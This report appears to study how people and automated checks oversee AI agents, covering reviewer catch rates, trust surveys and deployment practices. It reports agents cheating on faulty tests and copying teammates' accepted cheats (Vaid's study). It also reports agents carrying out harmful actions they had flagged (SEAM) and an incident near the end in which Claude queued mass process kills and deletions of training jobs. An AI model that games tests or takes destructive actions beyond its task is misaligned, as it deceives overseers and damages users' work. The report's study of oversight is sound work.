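| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the action's overall effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

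Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Stating the overall effect may have helped further, but with 20 people per prompt, the difference could easily be due to chance.

In real use, unsafe requests rarely make up half of the total. If one in a hundred were unsafe and the rates in the table still held, replacing the shortest prompt with the last one would stop about 31 more unsafe actions per 10,000 requests. It would also block about 580 more safe actions and take an extra 47 hours of reviewers' time. That would be worthwhile for large payments but clearly not for routine file edits.

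Reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of errors where errors are rarer, because rare errors are harder to catch. They caught 14% when one prompt in a session was dangerous, 39% when a third of the tasks hid a defect, and 45% with the shortest prompt when half of the requests were unsafe. These experiments differ in too many other ways to establish a trend, but the order is what we would expect from the luggage experiment.

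Explanations of what an agent did can mislead reviewers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that uses a web browser, with 12 people in each. The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. People found the most errors with a summary that set out the task's requirements, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach was reasonable.

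In the third study, a new display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. When people using the new display missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than people using the old one. A clearer explanation can therefore increase trust without helping people catch more errors, although studies this small can't rule out a modest gain in accuracy.

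Reviewing plans instead of individual steps calls for caution. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. An agent can also carry out a sound plan badly.

Better timing saves reviewers time more clearly than it improves their accuracy. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 39 of 48 participants preferred checks during the task to a single check at the end, and they finished sooner. The experiment did not test whether they caught more errors in ordinary work, where most runs contain none. Anthropic's results suggest that reducing the number of prompts is not enough on its own. Even if all the testers had stayed as alert as they were early in the session, they would have caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands.

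Reviewers could instead concentrate on the cases in which the agent is least certain. Wang and colleagues describe a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%, presumably because the second was better at identifying the cases it would get wrong. Highlighting uncertainty helps only to the extent that the agent is less confident in the cases it gets wrong, and benchmark tests show that it often isn't.

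Planting test errors in ordinary work would make errors less rare and show the organisation what share of them its reviewers catch. Airports do this by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. If the shop put 100 bad refunds into the approval queue over a few months and the supervisor caught 14, the true catch rate would probably lie between 7% and 21%. The shop would have to make sure none of the test refunds were paid.

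Dissanayake and colleagues found some indirect evidence that telling reviewers how they did helps. After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. There was no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain some of the gain. The effect of a single visible failure seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is suggestive at best.

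Improving the prompts may not be enough if reviewers lose the skills they need. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI weakens the judgement that oversight depends on, and that developers should treat overseers' needs as being as important as agents' capabilities. The gap between beginners and advanced programmers shows why a loss of skill would matter, though it doesn't show that agents cause one.

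### Whether adding a person improves the result

A reviewer can also make the outcome worse by overruling an agent that is right. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to produce better results than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse results than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

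Human approval may still be useful. In many of the experiments, a person made a decision after seeing an AI system's advice, whereas an approver can only allow or block what an agent proposes. If an action must pass an automatic check and also be approved by a person, adding the person can't let more dangerous actions through, provided the check works as before. At worst, it adds delay and blocks more harmless actions. People also know things that agents don't. In a later study by Shao and colleagues, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite, agents that worked with people did better than agents that worked alone.

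### Agents that check other agents

Other agents might catch more planted errors than people do. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, all the systems caught 93, because different systems found different errors. The seven they all missed were omissions, made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. An agent reviewing refunds might likewise spot a wrong amount but not a missing identity check.

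Litvak didn't count false alarms, which also accumulate when several systems each report problems. Adding more reviewers of the same kind may not help much. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a panel of nine model judges that made the same mistakes so often that they were worth about two independent votes.

Still, a separate check may help even if it uses the same model as the agent. *SEAM* (2026) found that agents operating a computer often recognised a harmful action when asked about it, but carried it out anyway. One agent noted that an MRI scan was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, then confirmed the booking. In more than four fifths of one model's harmful runs at its default setting, the agent had written down the conflict before it acted. A checker whose only task is to decide whether the action should go ahead could use that knowledge, while an agent trying to finish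 the booking might not.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents made up of a project manager and eight coders. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for a single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point.

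Much of the gap on this task came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams tested the complete program less often, so they found fewer harmful results, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. At the refund desk, one agent might confirm the order and another the amount, while neither checks whether the customer has already been refunded.

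Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with the power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. The experiments used only Claude models. They also used the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the standard, so they show how to make a team behave like one agent, which may not be the best way to behave.

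A reviewer can also catch bad work without preventing others from copying it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. Agents could pass it only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. In one experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat.

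Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents (34%) cheated after seeing a cheat in the team's shared record, nearly always one labelled as rejected by the reviewer. As long as the reviewer examines everything and almost never makes a mistake, the cheating mainly wastes work. If the reviewer caught only 71% of cheats, the rate at which the best of Litvak's systems caught planted errors, more cheating would let more bad work through.

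Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One message naming the faulty test and the rule reduced this to 12, and a second message reduced it to two. Warnings were much less effective once the cheat had been labelled as accepted in the shared record. This suggests that teams should explain why they rejected a piece of work, or keep it out of the record.

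The behaviour also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with one faulty test, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts in ordinary work.

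## Surveys and experiments on trust

People can lose trust only over mistakes they notice, so reviewers who miss most of an agent's errors will probably overestimate its reliability. People's stated trust in agents can also differ greatly from how much they rely on them.

### What the public says about AI

Most large surveys ask about AI in general. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the consulting firm KPMG, surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). Jersey Finance's *Global Study* reports that 46% were willing to trust AI systems. KPMG advises companies on governing AI, so it benefits if low trust looks like a problem to solve. The survey took place before agents were common.

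*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and the share using ChatGPT had risen from 34% to 44% in a year. Yet four in ten expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, and far fewer expected it to do good. Adults under 30 used AI more than older adults and were more pessimistic about it. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) adds that 59% lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

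More reliable AI wouldn't settle all of these worries. About seven in ten adults thought AI would make their personal information less secure, which could happen even if it never made a mistake. Few people had agents in mind. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, about three in ten named chatbots and fewer than one in 200 named agents.

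In June 2026, the polling company YouGov asked 1,126 US adult citizens what they would let AI do without human review or oversight. 28% said they would definitely or probably let it negotiate the price of a major purchase, and 25% would let it decide whether they got a mortgage or loan. Majorities said they definitely wouldn't let it drive their family on a highway or represent them in a legal dispute. Among people who used AI at least daily, 52% would let it negotiate, compared with 8% of those who never used it. A single survey can't show whether using AI makes people more comfortable with it or whether people who are more comfortable with it use it more.

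### Letting an agent spend money

Surveys about shopping cover agents more directly, but most come from companies with an interest in the results. MediaPost's *Study* (2026) reports a survey by the marketing agency Croud. Hale's *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (2026) describes one by Accenture, which helps companies adopt AI. The Paypers' *Zeta survey on AI holiday shopping* reports a survey of 2,000 US adults who already shop with AI, conducted for a company that sells AI marketing software. *Cztery kursy Ubera i znikomy ruch na Airbnb*, in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, cites research by the travel company Expedia and a May 2026 poll for Visa, which has an interest in agents paying by card. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* comes from a publisher that covers the payments industry.

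| Survey | What people accepted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Croud | Being "open to" AI purchasing on their behalf | 69% |
| Zeta | AI buying gifts within a budget, if they approve each purchase | 50% |
| YouGov | AI negotiating the price of a major purchase without oversight | 28% |
| Visa | Generative AI handling payments for them | 23% |
| Accenture | Agents completing transactions without their approval | 10% |
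| Zeta | AI buying gifts within a budget without review | 9% |
| Expedia | AI completing a travel booking | 8% |
| PYMNTS | An agent making a purchase on its own | 6% |

The samples differ, so the exact order of the results means little, but the wording of the questions clearly matters a lot. Accenture's headline finding was that 74% of consumers trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend, but only one in ten of them would let an agent complete a transaction without approval.

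Zeta's survey allows a fairer comparison because the same people answered each question. Although 92% of the shoppers were confident in AI's recommendations, only 9% would let it buy gifts without checking each one themselves. Half would let it buy gifts if they could approve the purchases first, and 40% preferred to buy the gifts themselves. Confidence in an agent's advice therefore doesn't reliably predict whether someone will let it act.

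SEON, which sells fraud prevention, surveyed 2,026 US adults in October 2026. According to The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents*, 50% were uncomfortable with an agent using their card details for a purchase they had requested. The survey also found that 68% used an agent at least weekly for a personal task. That is hard to believe, because eight months earlier only about half of Pew's sample used chatbots at all. Many of SEON's respondents probably counted chatbots as agents, so their answers may be weak evidence of how people feel about software that can spend money.

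### How few people use agents to book

Agents make far fewer bookings than even the most cautious survey would suggest. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands*, reports that outside agents booked four Uber rides in one week. Uber received about 320 million bookings that week, which included Halloween, according to TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off*. If agents had made even 6% of those bookings, the share in the PYMNTS survey, they would have made about 19 million. The meal delivery company DoorDash had received a few hundred orders from outside agents, while it handles nearly a billion orders every quarter. Airbnb called its share of agent bookings insignificant.

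Distrust can't explain all of this, because people also need a reason to use an agent. Uber says booking a ride takes about 50 seconds, so an agent can save very little time. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, says 80% of travellers enjoy planning their trips. Some companies refuse to deal with agents, and United Airlines is banning them from booking flights. The four rides are good evidence that customers don't yet want this service, but those customers might still trust an agent with a chore they disliked.

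People who distrust shopping agents may be right to. Rzeczpospolita describes a test in which Visa asked 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair-styling device. The agents bought correctly 57% of the time.

Approving each order would still be worthwhile for shoppers long after agents improved on that rate. Suppose that returning a wrong purchase costs a shopper $40 in postage and trouble, and that checking an order takes a minute of the shopper's time, worth 40 cents. If the check always catches a mistake, it pays for itself until the agent gets 99% of orders right. A shopper who approves every order from an agent that is 95% reliable is therefore not under-relying on it.

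### Developers who use AI without trusting it

Software developers have much more experience with agents than shoppers do. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. It also sells verified programming knowledge to companies that use AI, so it benefits if people think AI output needs checking.

Developers' use of AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). But ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that in the 2025 survey, trust in the accuracy of AI output fell from 40% to 29%, and 87% of respondents were concerned about the accuracy of information from agents. Trust may have fallen because people who had only heard about the tools began to use them and saw their mistakes.

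Stack Overflow (2026) describes a dramatic reversal in the latest survey, with more than 87% of respondents now having some trust in AI output, up from 31%. But the 2026 survey offered different answers from earlier ones:

| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 respondents |
| --- | --- |
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
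| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% combines every answer that includes some form of trust, even those from developers who trust AI only with low-risk tasks or who check everything before believing it. Counting only those who trust it for many tasks gives 23%, which would make trust look lower than in 2025. The old and new answers differ too much to show whether trust rose or fell.

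The measure of AI use also changed. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 17.2% of developers used no AI tools in 2026, which implies that about 83% used them. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that earlier surveys asked about the "development process", while the 2026 survey asked about people's roles at work and gave them a list of tool types to tick. Respondents are volunteers who mostly hear of the survey through Stack Overflow, so they may not represent developers in general.

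Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a smaller survey from April, allows a better comparison of worries about agents. Agent use among its 1,100 respondents was 59%, up from 31% in the 2025 survey. The share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a concern fell from 57% to 47%, and the share for security fell from 56% to 44%. A fall in strong concern is not the same as a rise in trust, and the samples may differ. Even so, the pattern of rising use and falling trust held up to 2025 but probably not after it.

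Most developers have kept control of agents even as use has grown. In the April survey, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely by themselves, and 60% blocked unapproved changes to systems. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) found that 67% of developers who use AI write code with it in areas they know well, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Developers can check familiar code fairly easily, whereas a mistake on a live system reaches customers at once.

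Some developers don't always check AI-written code, even when they distrust it. Sonar, which sells code-checking software, surveyed more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work in the past year. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports that only 4% fully trusted AI-written code to work correctly, yet 48% always checked it before committing it. Sonar profits from that gap, and a developer might reasonably skip the check on a throwaway script. However, 58% said they used AI on mission-critical services.

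JetBrains, which sells AI coding tools, found even wider use. In its survey of over 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily, according to @IT's *「毎日使う68％」 AIコーディングエージェントの現在地 プロフェッショナル開発者1万5000人に聞いた*. In its later report on nearly 29,000 developers, covered in IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*, 58% of those who regularly used AI spent more time reviewing its output and 42% spent more time correcting it, though 76% also said they worked faster.

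### What executives allow

The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026), which sells advice on controlling AI, surveyed 1,754 senior business and government leaders in July and August 2026. Every respondent worked at an organisation that already used agents, so the survey excludes organisations that didn't trust agents enough to use them.

Of these organisations, 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions, 21% let them initiate financial transactions, and 19% let them sign and execute contracts. Yet 55% named reliability or judgement among the top three barriers to deployment, and 99% had experienced an issue or near miss that needed attention in the past year.

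The 99% figure means very little because it includes incorrect actions that the organisation blocked before they had any effect, and EY didn't measure severity. A company that runs thousands of agent tasks a day can be expected to have at least one such incident in a year. The figure does show that incidents don't stop organisations from delegating to agents, since at least 40% of the organisations must have had an incident and also let agents make material decisions.

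In EY's survey, 6% of organisations said they could monitor, detect and recover from errors across most or all of their agents. Their leaders were more likely than other leaders to trust agents to carry out financial transactions without prior approval (54% against 33%) and to make regulatory filings (46% against 24%). Among organisations that reported incorrect actions, 77% of those with all three controls stopped all of them before they took effect, compared with 62% of the rest.

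About 105 organisations make up the 6%. The difference on financial transactions is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but it could have several causes. Good controls might make leaders willing to delegate, or organisations that delegate a lot might need better controls. Leaders who rate their controls highly may also be optimistic about other things. EY says that the results are self-reported and don't establish causes, and nobody audited the controls.

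The research firm Vanson Bourne ran a similar survey of 3,600 business decision-makers for Avanade, a consulting firm that installs AI systems for companies. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* reports that more than half said their AI could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. That is higher than EY's 41%, but Avanade's figure isn't limited to important decisions, and it covers chatbots, prediction software and older automation as well as agents.

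The same survey suggests that these companies are not especially comfortable with the AI they have deployed. Of the respondents, 87% wanted better ways to approve, monitor and control AI, 87% wanted faster authorisation to stay competitive, and about 79% wanted both. A company could reasonably want both if its current process is slow and ineffective, as a queue of approval prompts can be. However, Avanade has a commercial interest in these findings because it could sell remedies for both problems.

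### How trust changes after an error

Experiments can show how trust changes over time, whereas surveys measure it at one moment. In *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems* (1992), Lee and Moray had people run a simulated juice pasteurisation plant. Participants could control the pumps by hand or leave them to automatic controllers, and they rated their trust as the experiment went on. Faults in the plant reduced trust, but the full effect took time to appear, and trust recovered only gradually. In a 1994 follow-up, Lee and Moray found that people tended to choose automatic control when they trusted it more than their own ability to do the job by hand. This would help explain Uber's figures, since few people doubt their ability to book a ride.

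A simple model shows how such trust might develop. Suppose that each success an employee sees moves their trust slightly towards 100%, and each failure moves it towards zero five times as quickly. (The five is only for illustration.) If the employee sees a share q of the agent's tasks fail, average trust settles at

(1 − q)/(1 + 4q)

If the employee notices every failure, their trust settles at 64% for an agent that gets 90% of refunds right and at 95% for one that gets 99% right. If they notice only 14% of failures, roughly the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, it settles at 93% and 99%. The employee trusts the worse agent too little when they notice every failure and slightly too much when they notice only 14%. Improving the agent also raises trust much less when the employee misses most failures.

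Some experiments suggest that people judge machines' errors harshly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies in which people could tie their pay to forecasts by a statistical model or by a person. In some of the studies, the task was to use business students' applications to predict how well they would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

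This was a mistake, because the model was more accurate on average. But participants had to choose one forecaster for a whole set of predictions and couldn't overrule the model on individual ones. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers let some people adjust the model's forecasts of students' test scores. In one study, about a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could make limited changes. The size of the permitted change made little difference to how many chose the model. People who could adjust the forecasts also predicted scores more accurately, because more of them used the model.

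Approval prompts may have the same appeal. Zeta's shoppers were far more willing to let AI buy gifts if they could approve each purchase. Prompts could therefore lead people to use an agent even if, like Anthropic's testers, they rarely catch its mistakes. The feeling of control would then make people rely on the agent more without making its actions much safer.

### When people prefer the algorithm

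By contrast, in several experiments in *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), people moved their estimates further towards advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. Participants made an estimate, received the advice and could then revise their answer. The tasks included guessing a person's weight from a photograph and forecasting how popular songs would be.

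The two sets of findings are less contradictory than their names suggest. Participants in the 2019 experiments generally hadn't seen the algorithm fail, while aversion in the 2015 studies grew after people had watched the model perform. Logg and colleagues also found that people preferred the algorithm less strongly when the alternative was their own judgement rather than someone else's. Experienced forecasters gave less weight to the algorithm's advice than ordinary people did, which made them less accurate.

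If these findings held at a refund desk, trust in a new agent would start fairly high and fall sharply after its first visible mistakes. Experienced employees would resist it most, perhaps even on cases it handled better than they did. This prediction is tentative because the experiments tested single forecasts or estimates, not a tool people used every day for months.

Explanations can restore trust in an automated system, sometimes too much. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) gave people an automated aid for spotting camouflaged soldiers in pictures. After seeing it make mistakes, people distrusted even a reliable aid, unless they had been told why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted. An agent that apologises fluently for a wrong refund could have the same effect, even if nobody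 has fixed the cause.

People may also keep relying on a machine they have just seen fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, then filled the building with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 followed the robot, although half had watched it navigate badly minutes earlier. People escaping a fire are under much more time pressure than people choosing a forecaster at leisure, and an employee with forty cases waiting may be somewhere in between.

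In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested people's trust in AI agents. Their 248 participants used an agent that wrote a plan for an everyday task, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill, and then carried it out. Convincing but faulty plans easily misled people into trusting the agent. Participants could improve the result by taking part while the agent carried out its plan.

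The participants used the agent only briefly. Experiments that follow the same people for months, as an agent fails and improves, seem rare. Such experiments would show whether trust eventually settles near the agent's reliability, which matters more to an employer than how people react to a first mistake.

### Whether reliability brings trust, and trust brings deployment

Greater reliability may lead people to trust agents more, and that trust may lead companies to deploy them. The evidence for the first link is moderate. In the plant simulation, trust followed performance with a delay, and developers' strongest worries about accuracy eased between 2025 and 2026 as agents improved. But people respond only to the reliability they can observe, and public distrust of AI is partly about privacy and how companies behave.

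The evidence that trust leads to deployment is weaker. Developers adopted AI tools in large numbers between 2023 and 2025 while their trust in the output fell. Most respondents to Sonar's survey used AI on mission-critical services, though hardly any fully trusted its code. Developers could compensate by checking the work, and nearly half of respondents to the 2026 Stack Overflow survey said their trust depended on being able to verify the output easily.

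A company may also deploy an agent it doesn't trust because the agent costs less than an employee. Suppose an agent gets 5% of refunds wrong, each error costs $60, and running the agent costs 20 cents per case. The average total is $3.20 per case, compared with at least $5 for an employee. A manager who knows exactly how unreliable the agent is, and believes nothing it writes without evidence, can still save money by using it.

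Competition has a similar effect. Most of Avanade's respondents wanted faster authorisation to stay competitive, even though most considered their controls inadequate. Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026) describes Marc Backes, a software engineer who finds coding with AI less fulfilling but fears falling behind without it. His manager doesn't push him to use it. Managers elsewhere may order their staff to use agents, but none of these surveys measures how often.

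Trust alone may not be enough for deployment. Adobe, which sells AI tools to marketing departments, surveyed 3,000 executives and 4,000 consumers. According to TechRadar's *'Caught in that tricky middle ground'*, 43% of consumers would deal with a brand's AI agent if offered one, but only 16% of companies had deployed agents for customer support throughout the organisation. The main obstacle to expanding AI, named by 75% of executives, was the quality and integration of company data. For example, a shop with incomplete order records can't use a refund agent properly, even if everyone trusts it.

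Trust seems to affect how much independence people give an agent more than whether they use one. Libnanews' *Developers* reports, for example, that Uber attributes more than 70% of its proposed code changes to agents, with engineers still approving work or taking over where needed. The company's customers booked only four rides through outside agents in a week. Engineers have a lot of work to delegate and can inspect a change before it takes effect, whereas a passenger saves less than a minute and discovers a wrong pickup point only when already waiting outside.

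If so, making mistakes easier to catch and undo could lead people to delegate more, even without a better agent. EY's results are consistent with this but don't establish it. In SEON's survey, 50% of people said human support when something goes wrong would increase their trust in agents, and 42% named the ability to reverse mistakes. A shop could offer both with the agent it already has. However, 23% of respondents said nothing would increase their trust.

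## Field studies of how organisations fit work around agents

Companies that don't fully trust their agents arrange the work so that a person, a test or a spending limit catches most failures. Researchers who interview these companies or analyse their records can show which arrangements are common and what they cost.

### How teams run agents in production

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and surveyed 306 people who build agents (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). They began with contacts at large technology companies, then looked for other sectors and smaller organisations. They advertised the survey at industry events, on an online course and on social networks. Their main survey results cover 86 agents that were in use or in a pilot, but every question was optional and some have answers for far fewer agents.

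Among the 60 agents with an answer, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Stopping this early makes up for a lot of unreliability. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes ten steps without an error about 90% of the time, far more often than it completes a hundred without one.

Most of the interviewed teams (16 of 20) also fixed the order of the work in advance. For example, one agent helps clinicians get insurers to approve treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent has freedom within each stage but can't change the overall goal.

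People do most of the checking of agents' output. Of 31 survey respondents, 74% had people validate it and 52% used a language model as a judge, usually alongside people. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no fixed set of test cases and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. For many tasks there is no quick way to tell whether the agent was right. A mistake by an AI agent used in insurance may show up only later, as a financial loss or a delayed approval.

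Pan and colleagues call reliability the main obstacle to development. In their survey, 38% of practitioners gave top priority to "core technical performance", while 17% chose compliance and 3% governance. Core technical performance also includes handling more users, so the interviews are better evidence for the claim than the 38%. Some teams said that upgrading to a newer model could break a working agent, so they kept the old model running alongside the new one.

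The main results exclude agents that never reached a pilot, so they can't show that short runs and fixed sequences caused the others to succeed. Failed projects may have used the same methods. The models also date from 2025, and a team starting now might allow more steps.

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey in 2026, and the closest study is much smaller. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about software development. Seven companies used AI in production only as an assistant, four gave agents bounded tasks such as reviewing code or analysing faults, and one ran several agents together. Four of the 12 companies had experimental agents that could do more than the company allowed in daily work.

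Agents at these companies lacked information that was scattered across departments or too confidential to share. Tests also couldn't establish whether a result was what the company wanted, so somebody still had to read it. The sample is small and came from professional networks, but the findings agree with those of Pan and colleagues on the need for human review. A survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, similarly found that people verify 69% of agents' decisions, according to *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026).

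### Working patterns

Giving an agent a narrow task is the simplest way to limit what can go wrong. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes a platform that ran for 78 days in three of Tencent's recommendation businesses. Its agents make choices at set decision points and do not control the whole process. A refund desk could work the same way. Ordinary software would find the order and send the payment, and the agent would decide only whether the fault a customer describes in a kettle counts as damage.

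The Tencent platform also has a person, in effect, approve a plan before the agent acts. The agent diagnoses the problem, a card appears in the company's messaging app, and a person responds before the system carries anything out. The platform keeps the cards as a record, and answering the same card again has no effect. Ao and colleagues had tried this in only 16 runs over eight days, so it is more an example of the method than evidence that it works.

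An agent that needs more freedom can work in a copy of the live system. Only one of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed let its agent explore without a fixed sequence of steps. That agent maintains computer infrastructure and works in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes can't affect the live system. Its changes must pass automated checks before they leave the sandbox. Another team's agent investigates faults in live software but has read-only access, so the only direct harm it can do is to write a bad report. Working in a copy suits coding better than issuing refunds, because a refund is only useful if the customer is actually paid.

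Work in a copy usually ends with a review of the result. Programmers submit a pull request, a proposed change that other people can inspect before merging it into the main code. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, describes how Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests for the morning. Agents on Zhou's team study errors in the driving software, propose a change, run experiments and continue from the results. They can do this overnight without asking anyone because they can use a score to check whether a change helped.

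*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) reports that each week, after human review, the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 pull requests produced by agents. If each review took 20 minutes, the reviews would occupy about 11 people full time. The paper also reports that agents at the bank DBS draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees.

Some companies review only a sample of routine cases. Two of the teams in the production study have a second model score its confidence in each of the agent's answers. Experts then review the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. A random sample catches few errors by itself. If an agent closes 1,000 refunds a week and gets 2% wrong, a reviewer who checks 50 at random will see about one of the 20 mistakes. The sample is more useful for detecting a rise in the error rate. If the rate rose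 to 10%, the 50 refunds would contain about five mistakes, and the chance of seeing none would be about half a percent.

A company that escalates doubtful cases to staff has to decide how doubtful a case must be. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested a way to decide this at Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models. An agent reads a patient's record, answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and states its confidence. A rule might then send every case below a certain confidence to a clinician. The researchers look for the cheapest rule that meets a reliability target, then test it unchanged on cases they didn't use to choose it.

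Wang and colleagues cite this study's comparison of two similarly accurate agents. The reliability target was only 76%, and both agents got over 72% of cases right on their own. Reviewing three or four cases in ten is a lot of work to gain a few percentage points, though some of that review may be needed to meet the target with enough statistical confidence.

Companies can also give an agent more independence as its record grows. Pan and colleagues found that teams often release an agent to their own employees first, because mistakes do less harm there and experts are nearby. At Garner Health, which gave Claude Code to all 550 employees, the engineering manager Evan Magnussen told Vorwerck that usage records and fairly standard workflows gave the company more confidence. Vorwerck gives no error rates, so it is unclear how good Claude Code's record was.

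Evidence of reliability accumulates most slowly for the cases where it matters most. If one refund in 20 is above the shop's $500 limit, the shop would need about 6,000 refunds to get the 300 or so large ones required to rule out an error rate of 1%. A good record on small refunds can't replace this evidence if large refunds are harder.

### Claude Code's move to automatic permission checks

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic gave its agent more independence for a very large number of users at once. New Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans began using an automatic permission check instead of approval prompts, unless the user had already chosen another default. Large companies and developers using Claude through the API still had to switch on the automatic check, so that their administrators could review the change first. In late October, Anthropic extended the default to most of its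 other apps on the same plans.

A user's narrow rules still apply when the check is in place, but Claude Code sets aside any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, since it would let almost anything skip the check. Anthropic designed the check never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets outside the company. To take one of these actions, a user has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, the check also receives information about what would be lost.

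Anthropic made the change partly because its paid testers had approved most of the dangerous commands, and partly because the prompts slow people down. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. Anthropic also says that business customers who adopted the check produce about 25% more pull requests, although keen adopters may have been more productive anyway.

The check has stopped serious mistakes at Anthropic. In one long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. The check flagged the commands before they ran.

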